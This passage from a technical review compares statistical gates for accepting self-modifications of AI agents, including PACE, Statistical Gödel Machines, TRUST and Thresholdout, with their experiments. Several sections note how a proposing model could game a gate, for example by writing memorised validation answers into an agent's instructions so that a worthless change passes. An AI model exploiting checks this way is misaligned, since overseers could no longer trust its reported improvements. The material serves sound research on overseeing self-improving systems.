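PACE uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. With two wins, a loss and another win, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, 1.13 and 1.69.

If the two versions are equally good, the average factor per differing item is $\tfrac12 \times 1.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the game is fair. If the candidate is worse, the gambler loses money on average. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich:

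$$\Pr\left(E \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average final wealth would be above 1, since wealth can't be negative. But no stopping rule can make a fair game with limited losses profitable. The bound covers all moments at once, so the gate can check after every item without raising the error rate. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. Within the first 20 differing items, an equally good candidate passes PACE 2.1% of the time, about as often as it passes a single exact test after 20.

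The bet must be less than 1, because a single loss after staking everything would reduce the wealth to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Ramdas and colleagues call staking everything "betting the farm". For graded marks between 0 and 1, the gate can multiply $E$ by $1 + \lambda d$, where $d$ is the candidate's mark minus the incumbent's. The game is still fair if the average difference is zero.

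With PACE's settings, a candidate with $\ell$ losses needs

$$w \ge \frac{\ln 20 + \ell \ln 2}{\ln 1.5} \approx 7.4 + 1.7\,\ell$$

wins. Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$, but seven give only 17.1. A candidate with five losses needs 16 wins, while the exact test on a fixed number of items requires 13. The lead over the incumbent must be at least eight items in every case. On a validation set of 40 pass/fail items this is 20 percentage points, far more than most changes to a mature agent achieve.

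### Bet size and small gains

More data does not always help a good candidate pass. Wealth multiplies, so its long-run growth depends on the average of its logarithm. If the candidate wins a fraction $q$ of the differing items, $\ln E$ changes per differing item by an average of

$$q \ln(1+\lambda) + (1-q)\ln(1-\lambda).$$

For $\lambda = 0.5$ this is positive only if $q > \ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 63%. If the versions differ on a fifth of the items, a candidate that wins 63% of those has a true gain of about 5 points. A candidate with a 4-point gain wins 60% of them, and its wealth tends to shrink. It can still reach 20 through a lucky run, but even with unlimited items this happens slightly less than half the time.

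The bet that makes the wealth grow fastest is $\lambda = 2q - 1$, which is 0.2 for a candidate that wins 60% of the differing items. With that bet, the candidate needs about 150 differing items on average to reach the threshold, or 750 test items if the versions differ on a fifth of them. An exact test with 80% power needs about as many. So even the best bet can't reliably detect this candidate's 4-point gain on a test set of a few hundred items.

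Nobody knows $q$ in advance, but the gambler can split the initial wealth among several bets and add up the results. The sum is still an e-process, because a combination of fair games is fair. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the developer must choose the bets and their shares before seeing the data. Reporting only the bet that ends with the most wealth is not valid. The next table compares the wins needed at the 5% level. The mixture comes from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* and splits the initial wealth equally among bets of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

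| Losses | Exact test, one check | Bet 0.5 | Bet 0.2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| 30 | 46 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| 100 | 126 | 179 | 139 | 147 |

The smaller bet takes longer to detect an obviously better candidate and has an advantage only in long tests. The mixture stays fairly close to the better of the two single bets throughout.

Mixing bets can also lower power. Wu and colleagues calculated the power for a candidate that wins 55% of the differing items, with at most 512 such items and three checks. A single bet of 0.2 accepted the candidate 28.7% of the time, while a mixture of six bets accepted it 25.6% of the time. Both rates are far below 73.3%, the upper limit for any valid test at the same significance level with the same data.

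### The PACE experiments

Shawn tested PACE in June 2026 on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models stayed frozen, and in each round another language model proposed one edit to their instructions for solving grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The gate reused 40 validation items, and Shawn measured the effect of every decision on an audit set of 120 other items.

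One experiment, run with five random seeds, began with instructions that contained a deliberately harmful line, so removing it was a large improvement. The other experiment, mentioned earlier, was run with three seeds. It had no large improvement to find, and its agent chose its words partly at random. A false acceptance is an accepted modification that did not raise accuracy on the audit set.

| Model and experiment | Greedy: changes accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in audit accuracy | PACE: changes accepted per run | PACE: change in audit accuracy |
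|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, planted improvement | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| 3 billion, planted improvement | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| 0.5 billion, none planted | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 points |
| 1.5 billion, none planted | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| 3 billion, none planted | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points | 0.0 | 0 points |

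In the runs with the planted improvement, PACE accepted that change every time and accepted nothing else. The greedy gate had a lower average for the largest model, but its gains varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the lower average is not reliable evidence of a difference. Shawn therefore presents PACE's advantage as reliability, not a higher average. A paired test on a fixed number of items did just as well, so the only benefit of stopping early in this experiment was that PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

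These results are weak evidence about power, because a gain of 57 points is a lead of about 23 items out of 40. PACE also detected the planted change with error levels from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 validation items, but any reasonable test would detect a change that large. A milder version with a true gain of about 18 points was harder to detect. The greedy gate obtained all 18 points, though 17% of its acceptances were harmful, and PACE obtained an average of 14. A gain of 18 points is a lead of about seven items out of 40, one short of the minimum. PACE would average roughly 14 points if it missed the change in one run out of five.

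When no improvement is planted, PACE and the greedy gate clearly differ in how many changes they accept, but the greedy gate's false-acceptance rates are less certain. If two versions differ on a tenth of the 120 audit items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 2.9 points, so the audit could easily count a small real improvement as a false acceptance. The audit also tested the agent without random word choice, although the agent used random word choice while it was being improved. PACE's acceptance rates of 0.3 mean that it accepted one change in three runs for each of the two smaller models, and the reported averages imply that the audit counted both changes as false acceptances.

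The pattern was similar on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). All the experiments used one family of small models and one proposer, and they tested only edits to instructions, so they don't show how PACE would perform with agents that rewrite code.

An independent comparison suggests that low power is PACE's main weakness. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* reports 30-round runs with two newer models on three benchmarks, using up to 40 items per test. PACE made no false acceptances in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, but it accepted only 4% to 16% of the candidates that were better on held-out items, compared with 38% to 60% for the greedy gate.

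Even so, with both models, PACE finished ahead of the greedy gate on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, and behind it on the other two benchmarks. The agents started with deliberate weaknesses, so a few large repairs probably accounted for much of the gain. PACE would accept far fewer changes to a mature agent whose remaining improvements are all small.

### When the guarantee fails

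PACE's 5% limit applies separately to each candidate that is no better than the incumbent, so controlling errors over a whole run requires further rules.

The guarantee also requires that, for such a candidate, the next differing item is no more likely to be a win than a loss, whatever has happened before. Reused items can break this condition. Suppose the proposer reads eight validation items that the incumbent failed and writes their solutions into the agent's instructions. The candidate wins those eight items and ties on the rest, so its wealth reaches 25.6 and PACE accepts it, even though it is no better than the incumbent on new tasks. The guarantee does not cover this case because the wins were predictable from the start.

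The gate's decisions alone can cause a milder form of this bias, as in the coin-tossing example. Shawn treats the effect of reuse across rounds as an empirical question and makes no theoretical claim about it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also uses a paired anytime-valid test but acknowledges that it has no proof of safety when the proposer can exploit weaknesses in the gate.

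In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, items that no earlier test has used satisfy the fairness condition. For reused items, the proof assumes an upper limit on the bias, but the paper offers no way to determine that limit from data.

### Accuracy on a pool and accuracy on new tasks

Drawing new random samples from a fixed pool of items restores a valid test, but only of whether the candidate is more accurate than the incumbent on that pool. Wu and colleagues prove this for the case where both versions are frozen and scoring is deterministic, so each version has a fixed result on every item. The gate draws items at random with replacement, so the expected difference on each draw equals the difference in accuracy over the whole pool, even if the proposer has seen every item.

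The candidate that memorised eight answers is 20 points more accurate than the incumbent on the 40 validation items. A pool certificate for it would be correct but would not be evidence about performance on new tasks. It is also unnecessary for a pool of 40 items, because the gate can run both versions on all of them and measure the exact difference.

The proof of the narrower claim fails if the proposer sees the draws before the candidate is final, if the gate drops items because of their results, or if either version changes during the test. It also fails if an old sample is counted again as a new draw.

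Wu and colleagues used this method to improve an image classifier, with a pool of 49,968 images and 25,000 draws per test. The first candidate won 3,941 draws and lost 954, a gain of 11.9 points, and became the incumbent. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images that guided its selection, but on the pool it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 separate audit images, the two candidates gained 12.0 and 0.04 points. The pool results matched the audit closely, as expected when the pool is large, the gate has used it only twice and its images have not guided training.

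Certifying that the candidate has a higher true score requires a confirmation set, preferably one that has not been used before. Suppose the set has 600 items and the two versions differ on 120 of them. The exact test requires a measured gain of 3.3 points. If its wealth has not crossed the threshold earlier, an e-process requires a gain of 4.7 points at the last item with a bet of 0.2, and 6.3 points with PACE's bet of 0.5. The exact test is therefore the better choice when the system can run all 600 items. An e-process is more useful when each item takes a long time to run, or when new items keep arriving and the total is unknown.

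## Limiting false acceptances over a whole run

Because of the multiple comparisons problem, a gate that tests each candidate at the 5% level can make many false acceptances over a run. To get a guarantee for the whole run, the developer must choose which error to limit, and that choice largely determines how many real improvements the gate misses.

### Three error targets

- The error per candidate is the probability that one particular worthless candidate passes. PACE limits this.
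- The familywise error rate is the probability that the run contains any false acceptance at all.
- The false discovery rate is the expected share of acceptances that are false.

Suppose a run tests 100 candidates, of which 20 are real improvements and 80 have no effect. Suppose also that the tests are independent and that a test at the 5% level detects each real improvement 80% of the time.

| What the gate limits | Level of each test | Real improvements accepted | False acceptances | Probability of any false acceptance |
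|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error per candidate, to 5% | 5% | 16 | 4 | 98% |
| Share of acceptances that are false, to 10% | 1.8% | 13 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Probability of any false acceptance, to 5% | 0.05% | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |

On the same data, the strictest target misses about three-quarters of the improvements that the 5% test finds, while limiting the share misses less than a fifth. The 1.8% level depends on how many candidates are real improvements. Nobody knows that number beforehand, so methods that limit the share adjust the level during the run.

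### "Not worse" approvals in medical software

Regulators of medical software faced this problem before developers of self-improving agents did. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only algorithms that stay fixed. That year it proposed letting companies deploy updates under a procedure agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied what such a procedure should require.

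Under one definition, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and not worse by more than a fixed margin on any other. The margin allows useful trade-offs, but small permitted losses can add up over several updates. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Each new drug is almost as good as the last one, but after several approvals the newest is clearly worse than the first.

In one simulation, the margin was 5 percentage points, and the software started with a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it identifies) of about 79%. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. Every update was therefore acceptable on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that tested each update against the latest approved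 version approved about nine updates over 200 periods, and both measures fell to about 72%. A policy that required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version approved about one, and both measures stayed at about 78%.

Comparing every update with the original version does not solve the problem. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The policy that compared updates with the original approved nearly half of them and finished at 75%, while the policies that compared them with the latest approved version, or with all approved versions, finished at about 80%. The gate in Nakajima's *Regimes* would have the same weakness if it compared candidates with the original agent.

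The policy that checks all approved versions also has an error budget, which Feng and colleagues call alpha-wealth. Each test uses part of this budget, which is restored when the test drops out of a moving window. Their simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 periods, so the guarantee permits about two over 150 periods. If the window never ends, the budget is never restored and the tests gradually lose the power to approve anything, which statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues conclude that no policy they studied can limit errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic procedure in between.

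The budget lowered final performance only slightly when good proposals kept coming. In a simulation where the developer retrained the software on growing data, the strict policy finished 0.4 to 0.6 points below a policy that approved everything, but took longer to reach that level. Small improvements that had failed separately eventually added up to one large enough to pass. A self-improvement loop gets this benefit only if the search can keep building on changes that the strict test has not yet confirmed.

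All these guarantees assume stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change over time, the strict policy finished at 63%, while keeping the original version would have scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier method limits errors only if the data come independently from the same distribution over the whole period.

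### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, applies the strictest of the three targets to self-modification. Wu and colleagues demand a strict improvement over the incumbent, with no margin for small losses. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Propose candidates and screen them on development data as often as desired.
2. Freeze the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
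3. Reserve an error level $\alpha_k$ for this test, the $k$-th of the run, in a permanent record.
4. Run the test on confirmation data, and install the candidate only if it passes and is identical to the frozen version.
5. Record the result. The reserved error counts as spent even if the candidate failed or the test broke off.

Screening uses none of the budget, because a candidate that passes screening still has to pass the test. The value of $k$ must carry over when the program restarts, because resetting it to 1 would give the run a second budget.

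The guarantee follows from the union bound. Let $F_k$ be the event that the $k$-th test accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. A valid test keeps the probability of this at or below $\alpha_k$, whatever happened earlier in the run. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance}) \le \sum_k \Pr(F_k) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the budget for the whole run, for example 5%. The tests need not be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier results. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change is a real improvement and the true score never falls.

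If the number of tests $K$ is known, the Bonferroni correction gives each one $\delta/K$. For a run of unknown length, Wu and colleagues use

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

Neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, so the first $K$ tests spend $\delta\,(1 - \frac{1}{K+1})$, which never exceeds $\delta$.

Other schedules work if their terms sum to at most $\delta$. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* points out that the natural-looking choice $\delta/(2k\ln^2(k+1))$ sums to $1.69\,\delta$, so a nominal 5% budget would be 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with 3.39 fixes this. The corrected schedule is stricter than that of Wu and colleagues from the second test to about the fiftieth, and looser after that.

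### What the budget costs in power

The next table shows how power falls as the run uses up its budget, for Wu and colleagues' candidate from the previous section, which wins 55% of at most 512 differing items. It gives the power of their test and the highest power that any test could have. The last two columns are for the exact test from the previous section. They give the number of wins it requires from a candidate with no losses and, relative to one test at 5%, the approximate number of items it needs for 80% power.

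| Test | Level | Power of the test used | Highest possible power | Wins needed without a loss | Relative number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a run-wide budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% | 5 | 1 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% | 6 | 1.3 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% | 7 | 1.7 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% | 12 | 2.8 |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 16 | 3.8 |

By the tenth test, power has fallen from 28.7% to 4.6%. A better test could triple that, but only to about 14%. For 80% power, the candidate would need about 1,700 differing items instead of 512.

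The last column shows that the number of items needed grows slowly. The level at the fortieth test is more than 1,600 times stricter than 5%, but the test needs less than four times as many items as one at 5%. The loop can therefore avoid alpha-death for improvements of a fixed size if later tests can use more data. Wu and colleagues prove a limit for tests that cannot grow. If the levels add up to a finite budget and there is a fixed cap on how strong one test's evidence for a candidate can be, the loop will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. For 512 items, the theorem's bound on the number of acceptances is $2^{512}\delta$, which is too large to give a useful estimate of when they stop.

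### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

The first experiment tried to improve a numerical integration routine, which approximates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Each version of the routine used a fixed number of intervals, from 8 to 64, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it computed within a tolerance. Each of 2,000 simulated runs had 40 rounds. A proposed change first had to score higher than the current version on eight randomly drawn integrals. If it did, the strict gate drew up to 1,024 more.

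| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening and a 5% test per candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening and a 5% budget for the run | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Screening alone achieved most of the possible gain, even though three-quarters of its runs accepted a harmful change. With so few versions to choose from, a run can probably undo a mistake within a few rounds. The strict gate raised the final score by 1.8 points but used 8.9 times as many evaluations, and the simpler 5% test did just as well with slightly fewer. With a tighter tolerance, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as both tests with fewer evaluations.

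The strict gate did worse in a second set of simulations, in which 30% of the candidates had no effect and the others helped or harmed by set amounts. It made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for the 5% test per candidate. But nearly all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do no damage. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the strict gate accepted 0.3 real improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the 5% test, and the final score rose a quarter as much.

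The 5% test did surprisingly well over 40 rounds because only about four candidates with no effect got past screening in each run, and the e-process, which has to stay valid at every check, accepted each of them only about 1% of the time. Such a test may therefore have a low error rate over a whole run, but it does not formally guarantee one.

The third experiment was the image classifier run described in the previous section, in which the gate accepted the first candidate and rejected the second. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and in each round tried three learning rates from the current version. The two tests had levels of 2.5% and 0.83%, but the budget made no difference to either decision, since the second candidate lost more draws than it won. The run shows that strict testing can take little time. Training took 4.1 hours,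 and the model's predictions for both tests, of 25,000 draws each, took about a minute. For an agent that needs minutes per task, testing would take longer than training.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad acceptances

TRUST, a gate published in November 2026, limits the expected share of accepted modifications that are bad, rather than the probability of accepting any bad ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* defines a bad acceptance as one that lowers the true score by at least a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 10 points and $q$, the limit on the expected share, was 30%.

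The budget starts at $B_1 = q$. If the gate has accepted $R$ changes before round $t$, and it assigns a fraction $\rho_t$ of the remaining budget $B_t$ to this round, the level of the test and the charge to the budget are

$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t\,(R+1), \qquad c_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{R+1},$$

with an upper limit on $\alpha_t$. By default each round gets an equal part of what is left. In a run of 30 rounds with $q$ = 30%, every round then costs one percentage point of budget. The first test has a level of 1%, and after four acceptances the level is 5%. Under the schedule of Wu and colleagues, the levels would only have fallen.

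The test can loosen after each acceptance because one bad change makes up a smaller share of a longer list. If the gate has already accepted $R$ changes, accepting a bad one in this round adds at most $1/(R+1)$ to the final share of accepted changes that are bad. A bad change passes with probability at most $\alpha_t$, so it adds at most $\alpha_t/(R+1) = c_t$ on average. The values $c_t$ never sum to more than $q$, so the expected share is also at most $q$.

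A language model may adjust $\rho_t$ after reading the proposed change and the history of the run, but before the test. A poor adjustment wastes budget, but the guarantee still holds. In the one setting where this feature was tested, the final score was 44.9% with it and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

TRUST tests whether the candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, which is much easier to establish than an improvement. An identical copy of the incumbent would pass at the 1% level after about 280 items if the gate bets a fraction of 0.15 on each. The guarantee also allows bio-creep, because the gate compares each candidate with the latest version, as the failing policy in Feng and colleagues' simulation did. If ten accepted changes each made the system 9 points worse, none would count as bad.

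The gate draws its items from a fixed pool of 200 and applies a reuse correction, which requires more evidence when an item is likely to have served in an earlier test. The paper sets the correction's strength, $\beta$, to 0.01. At that value, the proof assumes that reuse makes a bad candidate look at most 2 points better than it is. A proposer that copies validation answers into the agent's instructions could easily exceed that limit. The paper reports results for several strengths in one setting, with no false acceptances at 0.03, 10% at 0.01 and 23% with no correction. It gives no method for choosing the right strength from data.

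### Results in six settings

The paper compared TRUST with other gates in the 30-round runs from the previous section. The language models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and the benchmarks were HotpotQA, DROP (reading comprehension that requires some arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). Each gate had five runs per setting. The table gives the gain on 300 held-out items in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement on those items, which is a stricter standard than the guarantee's.

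| Setting | Greedy gate | PACE | TRUST | Run-wide budget, Hoeffding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 (65%) | 10.2 (0%) | 11.6 (10%) | 0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 (45%) | 26.4 (7%) | 27.7 (0%) | 5.8 (0%) |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 (35%) | 29.7 (0%) | 31.5 (0%) | 0 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 (37%) | 13.2 (0%) | 17.2 (0%) | 0 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 (41%) | 28.7 (0%) | 34.6 (0%) | 0 |
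| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 (50%) | 26.2 (0%) | 26.5 (7%) | 10.8 (0%) |
| Average | 23.6 (45.59%) | 22.4 (1%) | 24.8 (2.78%) | 2.8 (0%) |

TRUST cut the share of false acceptances from 45.59% to 2.78%, but its average gain was only 1.2 points higher than the greedy gate's. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The greedy gate did better than TRUST in two of the six settings, in one of them by nearly 5 points. TRUST's lead of 2.4 points over PACE is better supported.

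The greedy gate made progress despite so many false acceptances because it also accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST, and because the deliberate weaknesses in the starting agents left plenty to improve. The largest fall in the held-out score during a run averaged 0.05 points for TRUST, against 5.0 for the greedy gate. On average, the greedy gate's score rose faster at first and then lost ground, and TRUST overtook it in the later rounds. Longer runs would probably favour TRUST more clearly.

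The two gates with a run-wide budget did very badly, with one accepting no changes and the other accepting three across all its runs. This was only partly due to the budget, because these gates also used weak tests. With 40 items and a level of 2.5%, the Hoeffding test that Wu and colleagues describe requires a measured gain of 43 points. The exact test would accept a gain of 15 points if the candidate lost no items. These results are therefore poor evidence of how much a run-wide budget hurts performance when the test suits the data.

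### Limits on certifying further progress

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, examine what happens as an agent gets close to a perfect score. Their first rule requires that a change gain enough on tasks the agent fails, and that it alter performance on tasks the agent already solves by no more than a set amount. The rule treats the whole permitted alteration as a possible loss. Let $Z$ be the share of tasks the agent fails, $r$ the permitted average alteration on solved tasks, and $e$ the combined measurement error. The rule can then certify an improvement only while the agent's true score is below

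$$1 - (1-Z)\,r - e.$$

If $r$ is 10 points and $e$ is 5 points, an agent that solves 80% of its tasks has a ceiling of 87% and can still improve, but one that solves 90% has a ceiling of 86%, so no change can pass, however good it is. A second rule uses each candidate's measured losses on solved tasks and can certify improvements that the first rule must reject. If the developer limits the summed error over the run, then with high probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the certified minimum gains.

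Cai and colleagues prove that, whatever the acceptance rule, the number of candidate runs needed to certify an improvement grows in the worst case at least in inverse proportion to the remaining distance from a perfect score. Their own construction needs sample sizes that grow with the inverse square of that distance.

They also looked for good changes that validation had rejected. Three ways of generating changes to a coding agent produced 288 outputs for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems. By the audit's estimates, 26% to 39% of the outputs met a target for improvement, depending on the method, yet only two passed validation on 48 tasks. This contrast overstates how many good changes were rejected, because the audit used only 56 tasks per group of outputs and its target allowed an average change of up to 50 points on tasks the agent already solved, so a candidate could meet it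 and still be worse overall. Further runs confirmed that one rejected candidate improved performance on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points. In validation, its estimated gain on previously failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for changes that alter the tasks an agent meets after deployment. The correction requires a bound on how much the changes can alter those tasks, which a developer may not know. Its author, Sengupta, acknowledges the missing safety proof mentioned in the previous section and also that the gate may reject changes indefinitely. The paper's live tests on software repairs left this gate out because it took too long to run, so they don't show how it performs.

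### When strict control is worth its missed improvements

In the example with 100 candidates, moving from a 5% test per candidate to a 5% budget for the whole run loses 12 real improvements and avoids four false acceptances. That is worthwhile only if an average false acceptance does about three times as much harm as an improvement does good. Compared with limiting the share of acceptances that are false to 10%, the 5% budget loses nine improvements and avoids 1.5 false acceptances, so a false acceptance would have to do about six times as much harm as an improvement does good.

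For most changes to an agent's instructions, the ratio is far lower. A test that accepts a neutral change 5% of the time accepts a clearly harmful one less often, so the changes accepted by mistake are mostly neutral. The developer can also go back to an earlier version. It is then better to test each candidate separately, or to limit the share of accepted changes that are false acceptances. Strict control suits changes that could do damage that is large, hard to notice or impossible to undo, such as an update to diagnostic software or to the part of an agent that decides which commands it may run. The score must then measure that damage, because limiting false acceptances based on average accuracy does not protect against a rare disaster.

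Strict control is also practical when there are few tests. In the earlier allocation of 2,000 labelled items, the search ran freely for 25 rounds at a time, with only four confirmation tests, each on 600 items. If the versions differ on a fifth of the items, dividing the 5% equally among the four tests raises the gain that the exact test requires from 3.3 to 4.3 points. This increase is modest because each test covers the combined gains of 25 rounds. The schedule for runs of unknown length would require 4.0 points at the first test and 5.3 at the fourth, so equal division is better when the developer knows the number of tests. Neither calculation corrects for using the same 600 items four times.

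## Differential privacy and the reusable holdout

An error budget counts the tests in a run, but it does not stop later candidates from fitting the particular items in a reused test set. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the scores can limit this overfitting. Computer scientists originally developed the technique, known as differential privacy, to publish statistics about people without revealing anyone's record.

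Protecting privacy and preventing overfitting both depend on how much a single record can affect the results. A hospital's statistics protect a patient if replacing her record with another person's would barely change them. Similarly, if replacing any one item in a test set would barely change the published scores, the proposer would write nearly the same candidates either way. Those candidates therefore cannot depend much on which items are in the set.

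### Definition, noise and composition

Let $M$ be a randomized procedure that takes a test set and publishes an output. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all test sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr(M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D') \in E) + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, replacing one item multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$. A positive $\delta$ allows rare exceptions to this limit.

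The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet this definition. Replacing one of $n$ items changes an average score by at most $1/n$. The mechanism adds a random error from the Laplace distribution with scale $b$, whose density at $x$ is $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$. Moving the average by $1/n$ changes this density by a factor of at most $e^{1/(nb)}$, so the published score is private with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{nb}.$$

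With 1,000 items and a noise scale of one percentage point, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, slightly less than the sampling error of a score near 50%.

Anything that a program computes from a private output, without going back to the test set, is just as private. Because of this property, called post-processing, the proposer may use the noisy scores in any way. Post-processing does not protect a loop that also shows failed test items to the proposer.

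Privacy weakens with each further score. By the simple composition rule, $k$ scores with parameter $\varepsilon$ have a combined parameter of $k\varepsilon$. A sharper rule allows a small extra failure probability $\delta'$ and gives

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

For 100 scores with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the simple rule gives 1 and the sharper rule, with $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, gives 0.49.

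### From privacy to accuracy on new tasks

A transfer theorem states that if published scores are private and close to the averages on the test set, they are also close to the true scores. Dwork and colleagues proved the original version. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, found a simpler proof, which runs roughly as follows:

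1. By post-processing, the complete record of the run, including every candidate and every published score, is private.
2. Imagine discarding the test set after the run and drawing another from all the test sets that could have led to the same record, in proportion to their probability. The new set and the record have the same joint distribution as the old set and the record. The published scores must therefore also be close to the averages on the new set, and so to the expected average over all such sets.
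3. Let $X$ be a random item from the test set and $\pi$ the record. When $\delta = 0$, Bayes' rule and privacy give
$$\frac{\Pr(X = x \mid \pi)}{\Pr(X = x)} = \frac{\Pr(\pi \mid X = x)}{\Pr(\pi)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$
The expected average of a candidate on the redrawn set is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its true score, so it exceeds the true score by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$.
4. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from steps 2 and 3.

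In the full theorem, $a_j$ is the published score of candidate $c_j$, and $\beta$ is the probability that any published score is more than $\alpha$ away from the test-set average. For any positive $u$ and $v$,

$$\Pr\Big(\max_j |a_j - s(c_j)| > \alpha + (e^{\varepsilon}-1) + u + 2v\Big) \le \frac{\beta}{u} + \frac{\delta}{v}.$$

A rough calculation shows how the error depends on the number of items and queries. Noise of scale $b$ adds an error of about $b$. Ignoring logarithms, $k$ scores have a combined $\varepsilon$ of about $\sqrt{k}/(nb)$, which adds an error of the same size. The sum is smallest when $b$ is about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, so the total error is on the order of

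$$\frac{k^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Sixteen times as many queries therefore double the error. With exact scores, they can quadruple it in the worst case.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score is wasteful if most candidates do not overfit. Dwork and colleagues therefore designed Thresholdout, an algorithm for a reusable holdout. The analyst may study the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each candidate $c$, Thresholdout compares the training score $\hat{s}_T(c)$ with the holdout score $\hat{s}_H(c)$. Its settings are a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$:

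1. Draw $\gamma$ from the Laplace distribution with scale $2\sigma$ and set $\hat{T} = T + \gamma$.
2. When a query arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is below 1.
3. Otherwise draw $\eta$ with scale $4\sigma$. If $|\hat{s}_H(c) - \hat{s}_T(c)| \le \hat{T} + \eta$, return the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, draw $\xi$ with scale $\sigma$ and return $\hat{s}_H(c) + \xi$. Reduce the budget by 1, draw a new $\gamma$ and reset $\hat{T}$.

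The analyst could have calculated the training score without the holdout, so an answer in step 3 reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. The noise in the threshold keeps the analyst from learning the holdout score by finding exactly where the agreement ends. The whole algorithm is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2B/(\sigma n)$, where $n$ is the size of the holdout set. This $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the total number of queries because only the queries in step 4 use the budget.

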